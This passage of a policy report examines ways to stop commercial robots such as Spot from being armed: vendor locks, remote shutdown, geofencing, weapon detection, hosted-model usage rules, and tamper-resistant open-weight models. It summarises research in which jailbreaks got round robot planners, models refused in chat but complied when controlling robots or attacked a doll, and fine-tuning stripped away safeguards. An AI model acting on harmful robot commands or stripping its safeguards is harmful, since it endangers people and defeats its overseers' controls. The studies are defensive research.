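Boston Dynamics could take over the decision and make Spot reject any connected device the company had not approved. This would be a strong lock against connected weapons, and Spot already has much of what it requires, since the robot verifies signatures and keeps a list of payloads. The restriction would also make Spot less open. A university that built its own sensor would have to wait for permission, and the company might be tempted to refuse a device that competed with its own. Approving organisations instead of individual devices would reduce the delay. Emesent could get one certificate for all its scanners, and a university laboratory could get one for its experiments.

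Even requiring the maker's approval would not affect equipment that never connects to the robot's electronics. Boston Dynamics' *Payload Developer Guide* allows customers to attach an inert payload to Spot's back without using its ports or network. A customer could mount a toolbox this way, or a gun with a separate trigger, and the approval system would not detect the difference.

### Shutting a robot down remotely

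Spot's terms of sale give Boston Dynamics the right to disable an armed robot, but the company's security white paper describes little that would let Boston Dynamics do so quickly. Company staff can log in remotely to service a Spot, but only with advance notice and the customer's consent, and the customer can block the connection without affecting normal operation. Customers also choose when to install updates. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Security* (2025) says that owners of the company's warehouse robot have the same control over updates and that the robot can work entirely offline, though the company does not recommend it.

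There are good reasons for these limits. The operator of a power station would not want an outside company to be able to stop its robots or look through their cameras at any time. A faster shutdown system would also increase the risk that an intruder could switch robots off.

In April 2025, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that one of Unitree's robots contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access. John Moolenaar, who chaired the US House of Representatives' committee on China, called it intentional, though the existence of a backdoor alone does not prove intent. Unitree replied that newer models, including the Go2 and its humanoids, had a more secure version and were unaffected.

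Five months later, researchers disclosed a different flaw that did affect the Go2, the larger B2 quadruped and two humanoids. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an attacker within wireless range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. In August 2026, a researcher disclosed two more ways to take over one of the company's humanoids, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*.

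A maker that cannot keep intruders out of its robots would struggle to protect a remote shutdown switch for its whole fleet, even though remote shutdown did not cause these flaws. A government could also order the maker to use the switch against a foreign customer, which is one reason armed forces object to this kind of vendor control. Anyone who gains complete control of a robot's software may also be able to interfere with its safety locks.

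A safer switch would stop one robot at a time, identified by its serial number, and would not let the maker steer it or see through its cameras. Boston Dynamics' remote service system already has some of the right features. Each credential works on only one robot and expires quickly, and the system records which employee received access. A thief could therefore do much less damage with a stolen credential than with a master key that works on every robot.

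None of this works on a robot that stays offline. Many legitimate customers work offline for security reasons, so a maker cannot treat a lack of contact as evidence that a robot has been turned into a weapon. It could make every robot stop working unless it checks in regularly, but then a lost connection would also stop inspections and rescues.

### Geographic limits and DJI's no-fly zones

A geographic limit prevents a robot from operating in certain places by comparing its position with a map. A maker could use one to keep its robots out of a war zone, or to restrict a leased robot to the customer's site. Excluding a war zone would also disable robots that rescuers were using there, and it would not have stopped the Chinese college that demonstrated armed robots on its own athletics field. Restricting a robot to one site would be more precise, but it suits a factory better than a fire brigade,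 which cannot know where the next fire will be. Satellite positioning is also unreliable indoors, so a robot inspecting a factory would need another way to determine its position.

Companies may not keep such limits in place, as DJI's camera drones show. In 2013, DJI voluntarily introduced a system to keep its drones away from places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. On 13 January 2025, it began replacing its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings in the pilot's app (DJI, 2025). It had begun similar changes in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

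DJI argued that pilots are responsible for where they fly and that regulators had never made its system compulsory. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration spokesperson confirming that the agency did not require it. DJI also said that the old zones had delayed legitimate flights. Even a pilot with official permission, including one doing lifesaving work for a public safety agency, had to apply to the company and wait for someone to review the request. A government help page, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, gave public safety agencies a model letter to send to DJI on their own letterhead.

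The company also described its system as educational and not a means of enforcement. That description is hard to reconcile with the system's requirement that pilots obtain an unlocking licence before they could fly.

It is unclear whether removing the enforced zones made flying more dangerous. DJI said it had no evidence that risk increased after the European changes, but it gave no figures. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) linked concerns about the American change to a collision in which a small DJI drone damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. Removing the zones cannot have caused that collision, which happened a few days before the change took effect. If anything, it shows that the enforced system did not prevent every dangerous flight.

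DJI kept its enforced zones for more than eleven years, a long time for a voluntary restriction, but it was able to remove them because no law required them. A lock against weapons might face less commercial pressure. Professional drone pilots often have good reasons to fly near an airport, while few inspection companies want to put a gun on a robot. Inspection companies would have little reason to complain unless the lock mistook their equipment for a weapon.

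### Detecting a weapon by camera, weight or recoil

A weapon detector could fill the largest gap in the other locks, because it might detect a gun that isn't connected to the robot's software. A Massachusetts bill would give companies waivers to test such features. The pledge's signatories have not published a design, so the best way to judge the idea is to consider what sensors could measure.

Software that recognises guns in camera images already exists, and some schools use it with their security cameras. Spot can run programs that recognise objects, and its version 3.1 release notes mention a fire extinguisher detector. Getting a useful picture is harder, because a quadruped's built-in cameras mainly face outwards to help it walk and avoid obstacles, and may show little of what is on its back. The maker could add another camera to the robot or its charging station, at some extra cost.

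Even with a clear picture, the detector would need a definition of a weapon. Bomb disposal teams use disruptors, which can look like guns and fire water or a projectile to break up a suspected bomb. Boston Dynamics promotes Spot for investigating suspicious packages, so a detector would have to allow for disruptors without treating every bomb squad as a threat.

A detector running on the robot would not have to send images elsewhere, but the maker's staff would need to see a picture to check an alarm. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, the robot's routine reports can include operating time, falls, collisions and the use of particular software functions, but exclude images and audio. Customers with the Enterprise version can turn these reports off. A detector that depended on remote review would therefore require a change in the company's privacy policy, or at least the customer's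 cooperation.

Weight is easier to measure but less informative. Boston Dynamics' *Configuration Requirements* limit Spot's total payload to 14 kilograms. The optional arm weighs 8 kilograms, which leaves 6 for other equipment, and both a rifle and a harmless sensor can weigh less than that. However, Spot's settings already include the position and centre of mass of its payloads. The robot could compare these with the load on its legs and report a discrepancy. This could alert someone to an undeclared object that never connected to the robot's ports, though it would not identify the object as a gun.

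Recoil would be more specific evidence, though it would come too late to prevent the first shot. Spot has force sensors in its joints and adjusts its posture when something disturbs it, so it might be able to detect the jolt. But falls, collisions and kicks also jolt the robot, and the hose on a firefighting robot pushes back too. Some weapons produce very little recoil. A record of recoil would probably do more to help investigators after a shooting than to prevent one.

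### Nineteen real alarms and eighteen false ones

Suppose a maker did produce an accurate detector and used it once a day to check a fleet of 18,000 robots, roughly the number of quadrupeds that Unitree sold in a year. Twenty of the robots are armed. Each check catches 95 percent of the armed robots and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. All the figures except the fleet size are invented.

The expected results on the first day are:

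- True alarms: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alarms: 17,980 × 0.001 ≈ 18

About half of the alarms on the first day are correct, a high share when only one robot in 900 is armed. But if the maker disables the 19 armed robots it has found, only one remains on the second day, while the detector again flags about 18 harmless ones. After thirty days, the maker has received about 540 false alarms and probably 20 true ones.

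If the errors are random, about 31 percent of the harmless robots will trigger at least one false alarm in a year. A maker that automatically disabled every flagged robot would therefore interrupt the work of about 5,500 harmless robots to stop 20 armed ones. The ratio would be worse if fewer robots were armed. With only two armed robots in the fleet, the first day would still produce about 18 false alarms and only two true ones.

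If errors were random, requiring an alarm on two consecutive days would reduce confirmed false alarms to about one every eight weeks, and the detector would still catch about 18 of the 20 armed robots in the first two days. In practice, some errors would repeat. A surveying instrument that resembles a gun one day will probably still resemble one the next. The second check would not remove that mistake, but a person could look at the instrument once and tell the system to ignore it.

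The harm from the remaining errors depends on what happens after an alarm. Boston Dynamics says that customers use Spot for search and rescue, gas detection and checking buildings after fires. If a false alarm shut the robot down in a damaged building, the crew might lose its gas readings or have to send a person inside. A robot that shut down on a staircase could also block it. Since version 3.1, Boston Dynamics has had Spot leave the stairs before sitting down and powering off when it loses communication or runs critically low on battery.

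Suppose 200 fire brigades each used one robot on 50 days a year. With the invented error rate and one check a day, they could expect about ten false alarms a year between them on those days. An exemption for emergency services would avoid these shutdowns, but DJI's experience suggests that the maker should arrange it before an emergency rather than make a crew apply during one. Exempting every police force would also free some of the customers most likely to arm a robot from the check.

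An alarm that prompted a review would be safer than one that immediately shut the robot down. If each review took 15 minutes, 18 false alarms a day would take about four and a half hours to review, which a company selling thousands of robots could staff. But reviews can still fail. In October 2025, gun-detection software at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a teenager's bag of Doritos as a gun. Security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and reported the alert, and police handcuffed the student.

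A robot maker would have to make sure that whoever can disable a robot receives the result of the review. The maker could first ask the owner for a photograph, and refuse the next licence if the photograph showed a weapon or the owner never replied. Waiting until then might let someone use an armed robot in the meantime, but a firefighter's robot would not stop during a search because the software had mistaken a hose for a gun.

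## Usage rules and refusals in hosted AI models

A lock in the robot detects a weapon, whereas the developer of a hosted model can check what the customer asks the model to do. The developer can set usage rules, train the model to refuse, screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. An integrator who runs a downloaded model, or who doesn't need such a model, does not face these checks.

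### One request, from the robot to the server and back

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. The model plans a robot's task and leaves the detailed movements to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model directs a Boston Dynamics Spot to fetch popcorn.

Suppose a customer wants Spot to follow a person in a red jacket. The customer first opens an account and accepts the terms. The customer's program then sends the model the instruction and a list of tools it can use, such as Spot's commands for walking and moving its arm, and streams the camera video. On the server, a separate program can screen the instruction before the model acts on it. The model either declines or returns a tool call, in effect "walk to this point". The customer's program passes the call to Spot, whose own controller moves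 the legs. The program keeps streaming video and the model keeps returning calls until the task ends.

If the model developer keeps records of these exchanges, it can compare them later and may notice a suspicious pattern across related requests for programming help that each look ordinary. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes how the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that seemed to belong to one Russian-speaking group, which was using them to refine and debug malware. This kind of monitoring is less likely to catch someone who needs a robot to follow one person only once.

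Closing the account makes the next call fail. Spot can still walk, but the customer needs another planner.

Screening also takes time. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, first tried a general-purpose model as the checker, but each check took about 20 seconds. A task needed ten or more checks, so the robot would have waited over three minutes. The researchers switched to faster models that return only a score or a choice. A robot following someone on foot would need checks at least as fast as those models provide.

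### What the terms cover

OpenAI said in January 2025 that its policies forbade customers to use its services "to develop or use weapons". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for its robot model, doesn't mention weapons. It refers customers to the general Gemini terms and also bans safety-critical uses, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. That arguably covers an armed robot, since a gun that fires by accident can kill. But the ban is aimed at malfunctions, and a deliberate shooting isn't a malfunction. A sentence about weapons in the card would remove the doubt.

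Google DeepMind also limits who can use some of its models. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), only early-access partners can use the vision-language-action model and a version that runs on the robot itself, while ER 2 is open to developers generally. The company therefore screens customers more closely for the models that move the robot's limbs than for ER 2, which decides what the robot should do next.

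Smaller services appeared in October 2026. Zhu and colleagues list the Pi API, the Dream API and PokeBot's RoboAPI, and the last two can control robot arms they have never encountered. These services supply skilled movement, and Zhu and colleagues argue that safety cannot be left to that layer. A typical vision-language-action model outputs only movements, so it cannot refuse a request. If its developer bans weapons, something outside the model has to enforce the ban.

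### The motorised rifle

None of the accounts of armed quadrupeds mentions a hosted model. The best-known case of a developer enforcing a weapons rule involves a hobbyist, who calls himself STS 3D, who built a rifle on a motorised mount. In a video that spread in January 2025, he told the device they were under attack from the front left and front right, and it turned and fired what appeared to be blanks at the nearby walls. OpenAI then cut off his access, as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*.

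OpenAI told Tangermann that it had "proactively identified" the violation and ordered the developer to stop before the journalist asked about it. But according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, OpenAI had viewed the video, so it may have learned of the rifle that way rather than through its own monitoring. A developer who built the same thing and posted nothing about it might have kept his account for longer.

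The model played a small part. Through OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for live conversation, it gave the rifle a cheery voice and turned loosely worded orders into instructions the machine could follow. Neither article describes the model using a camera to find a target. STS 3D owned the gun, motors and mount, and still had them after he lost his account. Gizmodo pointed out that many open-source models could do what OpenAI's model had done.

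The closure still had some value. It enforced the rule against a private person, although OpenAI had by then relaxed its policy on military work. It also took away his easiest route and warned other hobbyists. But the case was unusually easy to judge because he said "attack" aloud and a rifle was in plain view. If his own software had interpreted the order and asked the model only for a 30-degree left turn, the request would have contained no sign of a weapon.

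### Tests of whether models recognise danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model can recognise an unsafe instruction. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) describe the first in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used image software to add hazards to ordinary photographs of homes and offices, then paired the images with contexts and instructions. They drew other questions from hospital injury reports. The model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable. The evaluation set has 2,273 actions or instructions, about half of them with human labels. The best result, 84.3 percent agreement with people, came from a model that was given a written list of rules, called a constitution, to apply.

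One example is an instruction to grasp a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table, which may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. A model can make that distinction in the test because the question includes the robot's job. A hosted model often gets no description of the job, or gets one that the customer wrote.

ASIMOV-2.0 followed in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes tests using 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each image paired with a physical limit such as the most a robot can lift. The three leading models identified the likely type of injury in an average of 92.3 percent of the written scenarios. On the images, the models tested broke the stated limits 38.6 to 75 percent of the time. Parada writes that the newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic,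 tests whether a planning model rejects unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is unsure.

These benchmarks mainly test whether a model avoids causing accidents, such as by handing hot coffee to a child. That is useful, but an armed robot may harm people by doing exactly what its operator wants, without any accident.

### Refusals once the model controls a robot

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still comply when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the same five hazardous tasks, both as text requests and as robot control tasks. The models refused 73 percent of the text requests but about 19 percent when they controlled a simulated robot from camera images. Six of the models then controlled a real robot and refused in 18 percent of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every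 text request but never refused when controlling the real robot.

Models sometimes failed to recognise an object, or named it without identifying the danger. In 174 runs, models complied with requests to heat a pressurised can without mentioning pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cited those hazards when asked in text. In a few runs, the model identified a baby doll as a doll but still attacked it.

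Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, found a less uniform pattern. Alt paired harmless-sounding instructions with a hazard somewhere in the scene and tested six models in settings from chat to a simulated robot arm. Unsafe actions rose from 14 to 47 percent overall, but the three open-weight models accounted for the increase. The three closed models, which customers can use only through their developers' services, showed no measurable change. In 73 percent of the unsafe runs, the model flagged the hazard but acted anyway.

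It is unclear why hosted models did so much worse in the first study, but the tasks and some of the models differed. Alt's robots also had a command for speaking to the operator, while the control loop used in the first study gave models only a way to abandon unachievable goals, according to *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026). A model with no obvious way to object may be less likely to do so.

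How safe a model appears depends on the test. In Alt's runs, GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely at most 10 percent of the time in any setting. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, let it control a robot arm as a coding agent with access to files and email. It never refused, and it reached an unsafe outcome in 72 to 94 percent of their tasks, depending on how much reasoning they allowed. Results differ even in tests with the doll. *Inspect Robots* (2026) lists Astra among four models that refused to harm a human-shaped object in most trials, whereas *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* counts 17 attempts by Astra to stab the doll in 20 trials. The two counts probably come from different rounds of testing. To find out whether a model's refusals work on robots, its developer therefore has to test it with the tools and control loop that customers will use.

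### A guard outside the model

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. First, a language model that never receives the user's messages uses the robot's current map to turn general rules, such as not harming anyone, into specific limits. For example, it might forbid the robot to drive into an area where there is a person. A logic program then compares the proposed plan with these limits and substitutes a safe plan if the original breaks them.

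The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including looking for an object to use as a weapon and secretly watching someone. They used jailbreaks, which are messages crafted to get round a model's safety training. In simulation, the unguarded planner carried out up to 92.3 percent of the harmful requests. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 percent and still allowed every safe task. The rate rose to 5.2 percent when the attacker had full access to the guard's internal state. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all the attacks. Without jailbreaks, the planner in the simulation already refused nearly 99 percent of the harmful requests, so RoboGuard mostly helps against people who deliberately try to get round the planner's safety training.

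Zhu and colleagues tested a similar idea, using current camera images to check the task, each action and certain irreversible steps such as opening the gripper. Before they added the checks, six leading models caused or nearly caused harm in 9 to 77 percent of runs. With the checks, four of the six had no harmful runs in 13 tasks on a physical robot.

Both systems protect a robot whose owner wants it to be safe. In RoboGuard, the system's designer writes the rules. An integrator building an armed robot is the designer, and can write rules that permit shooting or leave the guard out. A model developer could run the guard on its own server, where the integrator could not remove it, but the guard would still depend on the map and images sent by the integrator's program.

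### "Follow the person in red"

A film crew might ask a robot to follow the person in red for a tracking shot, and a gunman might give the same instruction to keep a target in range. The robot's movements could also be identical. No amount of training in interpreting the instruction will enable a model to tell the two uses apart.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested an easier version of this problem, in which the request includes a reason. They added a harmful purpose to ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and either implied it, stated it as a fact or announced it bluntly. The vision-language-action model π0.5 completed the tasks about 95 to 97 percent of the time, whether the purpose was harmful or harmless. Three text-screening programs caught mostly the blunt requests.

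| Who or what read the request | Harm implied | Harm stated | Harm announced bluntly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% flagged | 33% | 92% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 2% | 94% |
| Human annotators | 82% | 96% | 100% |

People recognised most of the implied harm, so better screening could catch much more of it. To stop more than half of the runs with implied harm, most of the existing programs had to be made so strict that they also flagged about 10 percent of harmless instructions. But a gunman has no reason to mention a purpose, and a human reviewer who saw only "follow the person in red" would have to guess it.

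An integrator can make the request even less informative by having its own software choose the target and send the hosted model only a destination and a direction to face. The model then has no more information than Spot's software kit does, and video from the robot's built-in cameras would add little.

A developer could make its model refuse all requests to follow people, but then a robot could not carry someone's luggage behind them or film a runner. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in tests of robots that apply force to the human body, where safeguards reduced helpful contact along with harmful contact.

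### More context and less privacy

Checking customers' identities would help prevent misuse without intruding on anyone else. A model developer could check a business once, ask what its robots do, and, if the answer makes sense, give it access to commands that make a robot follow people. Hobbyists would lose some anonymity. A customer who lied could still get access, but the developer would have a name to give investigators.

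Pictures would reveal more. A camera aimed at the robot's back might show a gun, and a few minutes of video might show whether the person in red is posing for a film crew or running away. If the robot already streams video to the model, the added loss of privacy comes mainly from storing the pictures and letting staff look at them. At one picture a second, a robot working an eight-hour shift would produce 28,800 a day. In a home, these could show children, medicines and visitors who never agreed to the model developer's terms. Keeping only sessions flagged by a screening program would protect most of these people, but it would discard ordinary-looking requests that might later form a pattern.

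Pictures can also be faked, because the customer's program sits between the robot and the server and could crop out the gun or send old video. A message signed by the robot itself would be harder to fake. Spot's firmware already checks digital signatures, and a maker could have the robot sign a short message listing its serial number, its connected payloads and the weight on its back. The model developer could refuse to serve a robot that didn't send one. The message would contain no images of bystanders, but the maker and the model developer would have to agree on a format, and the cheapest robots might not support it. It also wouldn't reveal a gun that the owner had declared as a toolbox of the same weight.

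## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and tamper resistance

OpenAI could cut off the hobbyist with the motorised rifle because his device depended on a model that ran on OpenAI's servers. If he had downloaded an open-weight model, there would have been no account to close. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control who uses it or screen its inputs and outputs. The developer can still forbid weapons in the licence and try to build into the weights a safeguard that survives later fine-tuning. Both are especially difficult with robot models, because nearly every honest user fine-tunes them.

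### Robot models that anyone can download

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, publishes three vision-language-action models: π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. Its online repository, *openpi*, offers base versions trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, along with code for fine-tuning them. According to LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the public version of π0.5 lacks several components of the original, including the one that divides tasks into subtasks.

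NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots, in April 2026. NVIDIA (2026) calls it open and commercially licensed, and recommends it for factory work such as packaging and inspection. It has 3 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics processor. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions released OpenVLA in 2024. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations.

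The licences treat weapons differently. Ecosyste.ms' *openpi* lists the Physical Intelligence repository under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose, including weapons. However, Physical Intelligence built π0 on a Google model that has its own terms, so Apache 2.0 may not be the only licence that applies to the weights. OpenVLA's developers chose a similarly permissive licence for their code, but they built the model on Meta's Llama 2. Llama's terms, which Meta wrote for a language model, prohibit military uses and weapons development and extend to derived models, so the ban also covers OpenVLA.

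NVIDIA releases GR00T under its own Open Model Agreement. *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (NVIDIA, 2026), the page for one version of the model, allows commercial use worldwide. Whether a customer may put the model in an armed robot also depends on the agreement's other conditions and on local law.

Adapting these models takes little data. In its experiments, Physical Intelligence used between 1 and 20 hours of recordings to teach π0 a variety of tasks, compared with the 10,000 hours used to train the base model. OpenVLA's developers taught their model new tasks with 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. Results on unfamiliar robots are less certain. Physical Intelligence developed π0 for its own robots and warns that it may not work on others.

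Most of this work involves robot arms and humanoids. These models matter more for robots with hands, because a quadruped that carries a gun on its back doesn't need a model trained to handle objects.

### Whom a licence binds

A model licence lets people copy and use the weights on certain conditions. If someone breaks a condition, the developer can withdraw the permission and sue. As with terms of sale, the developer must first learn about the breach, identify the user and find a court that the user has to obey. It can enforce the licence against an American company that openly sells armed robots, but probably not against a secretive hobbyist, and a foreign army can ignore an American court.

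In the best-known breach, six Chinese researchers, from institutions that included two under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, adapted Meta's Llama 2 into a tool called ChatBIT. They described it in June 2024 as a way to gather intelligence and answer questions that might inform military decisions. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, quotes Meta as saying that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and against its policy. Meta had few ways to enforce that policy, since the researchers already had the weights. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, cites ChatBIT as an example of how hard such rules are to enforce after release.

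ChatBIT may not have been very capable. Reuters could not confirm its abilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that they had achieved much with only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is a little misleading, because Meta had already trained Llama on trillions of tokens and fine-tuning needs far less data than the initial training.

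Reuters found out about ChatBIT because its developers published a paper. The same Reuters report covered another paper, in which researchers at a Chinese state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics. People who want to keep a military project secret don't publish papers about it, so there have probably been more breaches than the known ones.

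A few days after the ChatBIT report, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. From then on, Meta's ban on military use applied only to some countries' militaries.

The PLA can also avoid American licences by using Chinese models. DeepSeek's licence once prohibited military use, but in January 2025 the Chinese company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction. That October, Baptista and Potkin (2025) reported in the Reuters article *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* that a dozen PLA tenders that year had indicated the use of DeepSeek models, while only one mentioned Qwen, a rival from Alibaba.

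Baptista and Potkin also described a PLA tender from November 2024 for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosive hazards. The tender does not show that DeepSeek controls robot dogs, because the article doesn't say that it named DeepSeek, and the PLA issued it two months before R1 came out. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied the robots. A better-supported example of DeepSeek in a military machine is the state arms company Norinco's combat-support vehicle, which Communist Party officials promoted as a DeepSeek product.

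Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek, which they acknowledge is a small number for a website that posts around 25,000 notices a day. They also found disagreement within the PLA. Experts at an artillery academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous machines and thought another DeepSeek model would suit them better, but warned that this model sometimes gave unstable or risky advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

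Even a developer that wanted to enforce its terms would struggle to observe this use on an isolated network, because the model sends no data back to the developer. A US congressional report found that the PLA had explored running DeepSeek, Qwen and two other Chinese models on such networks, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

People with no bad intentions also spread copies. OpenRAL, for example, legitimately distributes *rskill-gr00t-n17-libero*, a repackaged version of GR00T, under NVIDIA's licence. If NVIDIA deleted its own copy, OpenRAL's would remain, as would every copy on a private computer.

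A weapons clause is still worth including because it takes a developer almost no effort to write. It gives lawyers at a law-abiding company a reason to reject weapons uses of the model, and it gives model-hosting websites grounds to remove a version advertised for armed robots. But anyone who ignores the clause keeps a working model, so researchers have tried to build the protection into the weights.

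### Training a model against simulated attackers

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that such tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when the model can resist thousands of training steps. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples.

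A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant to survive this. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced an influential method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. During training, TAR simulates attackers who fine-tune the model, and it looks for weights that leave those attackers with little to show for their work. In slightly simplified notation, the developer chooses the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

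**λ₁ · E[ T(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · R(θ)**

attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. T is a penalty that grows when the attacked model is confident about the forbidden subject. E means the average over many kinds of attack. R is a penalty that grows when the model loses its ordinary abilities. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts, and for biology the researchers used 4 and 1.

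Tamper resistance would be trivial if the model didn't also have to remain useful to legitimate users. A developer could fill the weights with random numbers, and attackers would get nothing useful from them.

Before this training begins, the developer applies an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal response to the forbidden subject. One step of TAR then works as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of text about the forbidden subject.
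2. It copies the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps. It does this for several different attacks.
3. It measures T on each attacked copy and calculates which small change in the weights would reduce it. Tracing the effect of a change through all 64 steps would be very expensive, so the program takes a shortcut and applies to the original weights the change that would help the attacked copy.
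4. It draws a batch of ordinary text and measures R on the model that nobody has attacked. R combines the model's errors on this text with how far its internal activity has drifted from its starting point.
5. It adds the two changes together, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, moves the original weights slightly in that direction and discards the attacked copies.

The researchers repeated this 750 times. Their choice of T mattered. Rewarding the model for keeping its predictions spread evenly over many possible words worked better, and eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps. When they tried the obvious alternative of rewarding the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, the errors shot up in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered.

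Researchers tested TAR on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using multiple-choice questions on expert biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. The original model answered 70.5 percent of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. With TAR, the score was 28.1 percent before any attack and averaged 35.2 percent after 26 attacks. With four other methods, the score after attacks was between 61 and 66 percent, so attackers had recovered most of the knowledge those methods had removed.

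TAR reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It also did much worse at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against TAR and 72.5 percent against the ordinary model. The weaker protection of refusals is important for robots, because the worry is much more about what a robot will do than about what information it can provide.

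Other researchers re-examined TAR and a similar defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). They found that small changes to the original tests, some as minor as randomising the order of the training examples, could make both defences look far weaker. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so a defence that holds on average may be of little use.

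Qi and colleagues compared such defences with safes, which a testing laboratory may certify to resist an expert with common tools for fifteen minutes. They did not conclude that the defences are worthless, since a certification like this is useful because it is limited. They examined a claim that TAR could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a later version of their paper, which cites the criticism, Tamirisa and colleagues claim only hundreds of steps.

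### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR is meant to suppress knowledge a model already has, whereas O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the model from learning it. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they deleted every such document, which removed about 8 percent of the main training data. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

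They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. They found no loss of unrelated abilities. This is the strongest result so far for a safeguard in open weights. It makes sense that filtering beats suppression, because an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of reviving what it already knows.

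The attack still took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on an effective altruism forum, puts the cost at roughly $200. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 10,000 steps can run a few thousand more. They place more hope in the difficulty of collecting good training material. Experts spent more than $200,000 producing the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity data sets and tests that researchers in this field use, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

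Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage. Adding a second defence helped with this, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

In the broadest test of 2026, refusals held up poorly against tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight language models to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings of each. It scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that reduced a model's general ability by no more than a tenth. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74, including for five versions of Llama 3 with added defences such as TAR.

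Hossain and colleagues mainly tested whether models still refuse and did not test filtering, so their results do not refute *Deep Ignorance*. They do fit the pattern in the earlier work, where researchers have had some success in keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, at least for a while, but very little in preserving its refusals.

### Why a robot's skills are harder to remove

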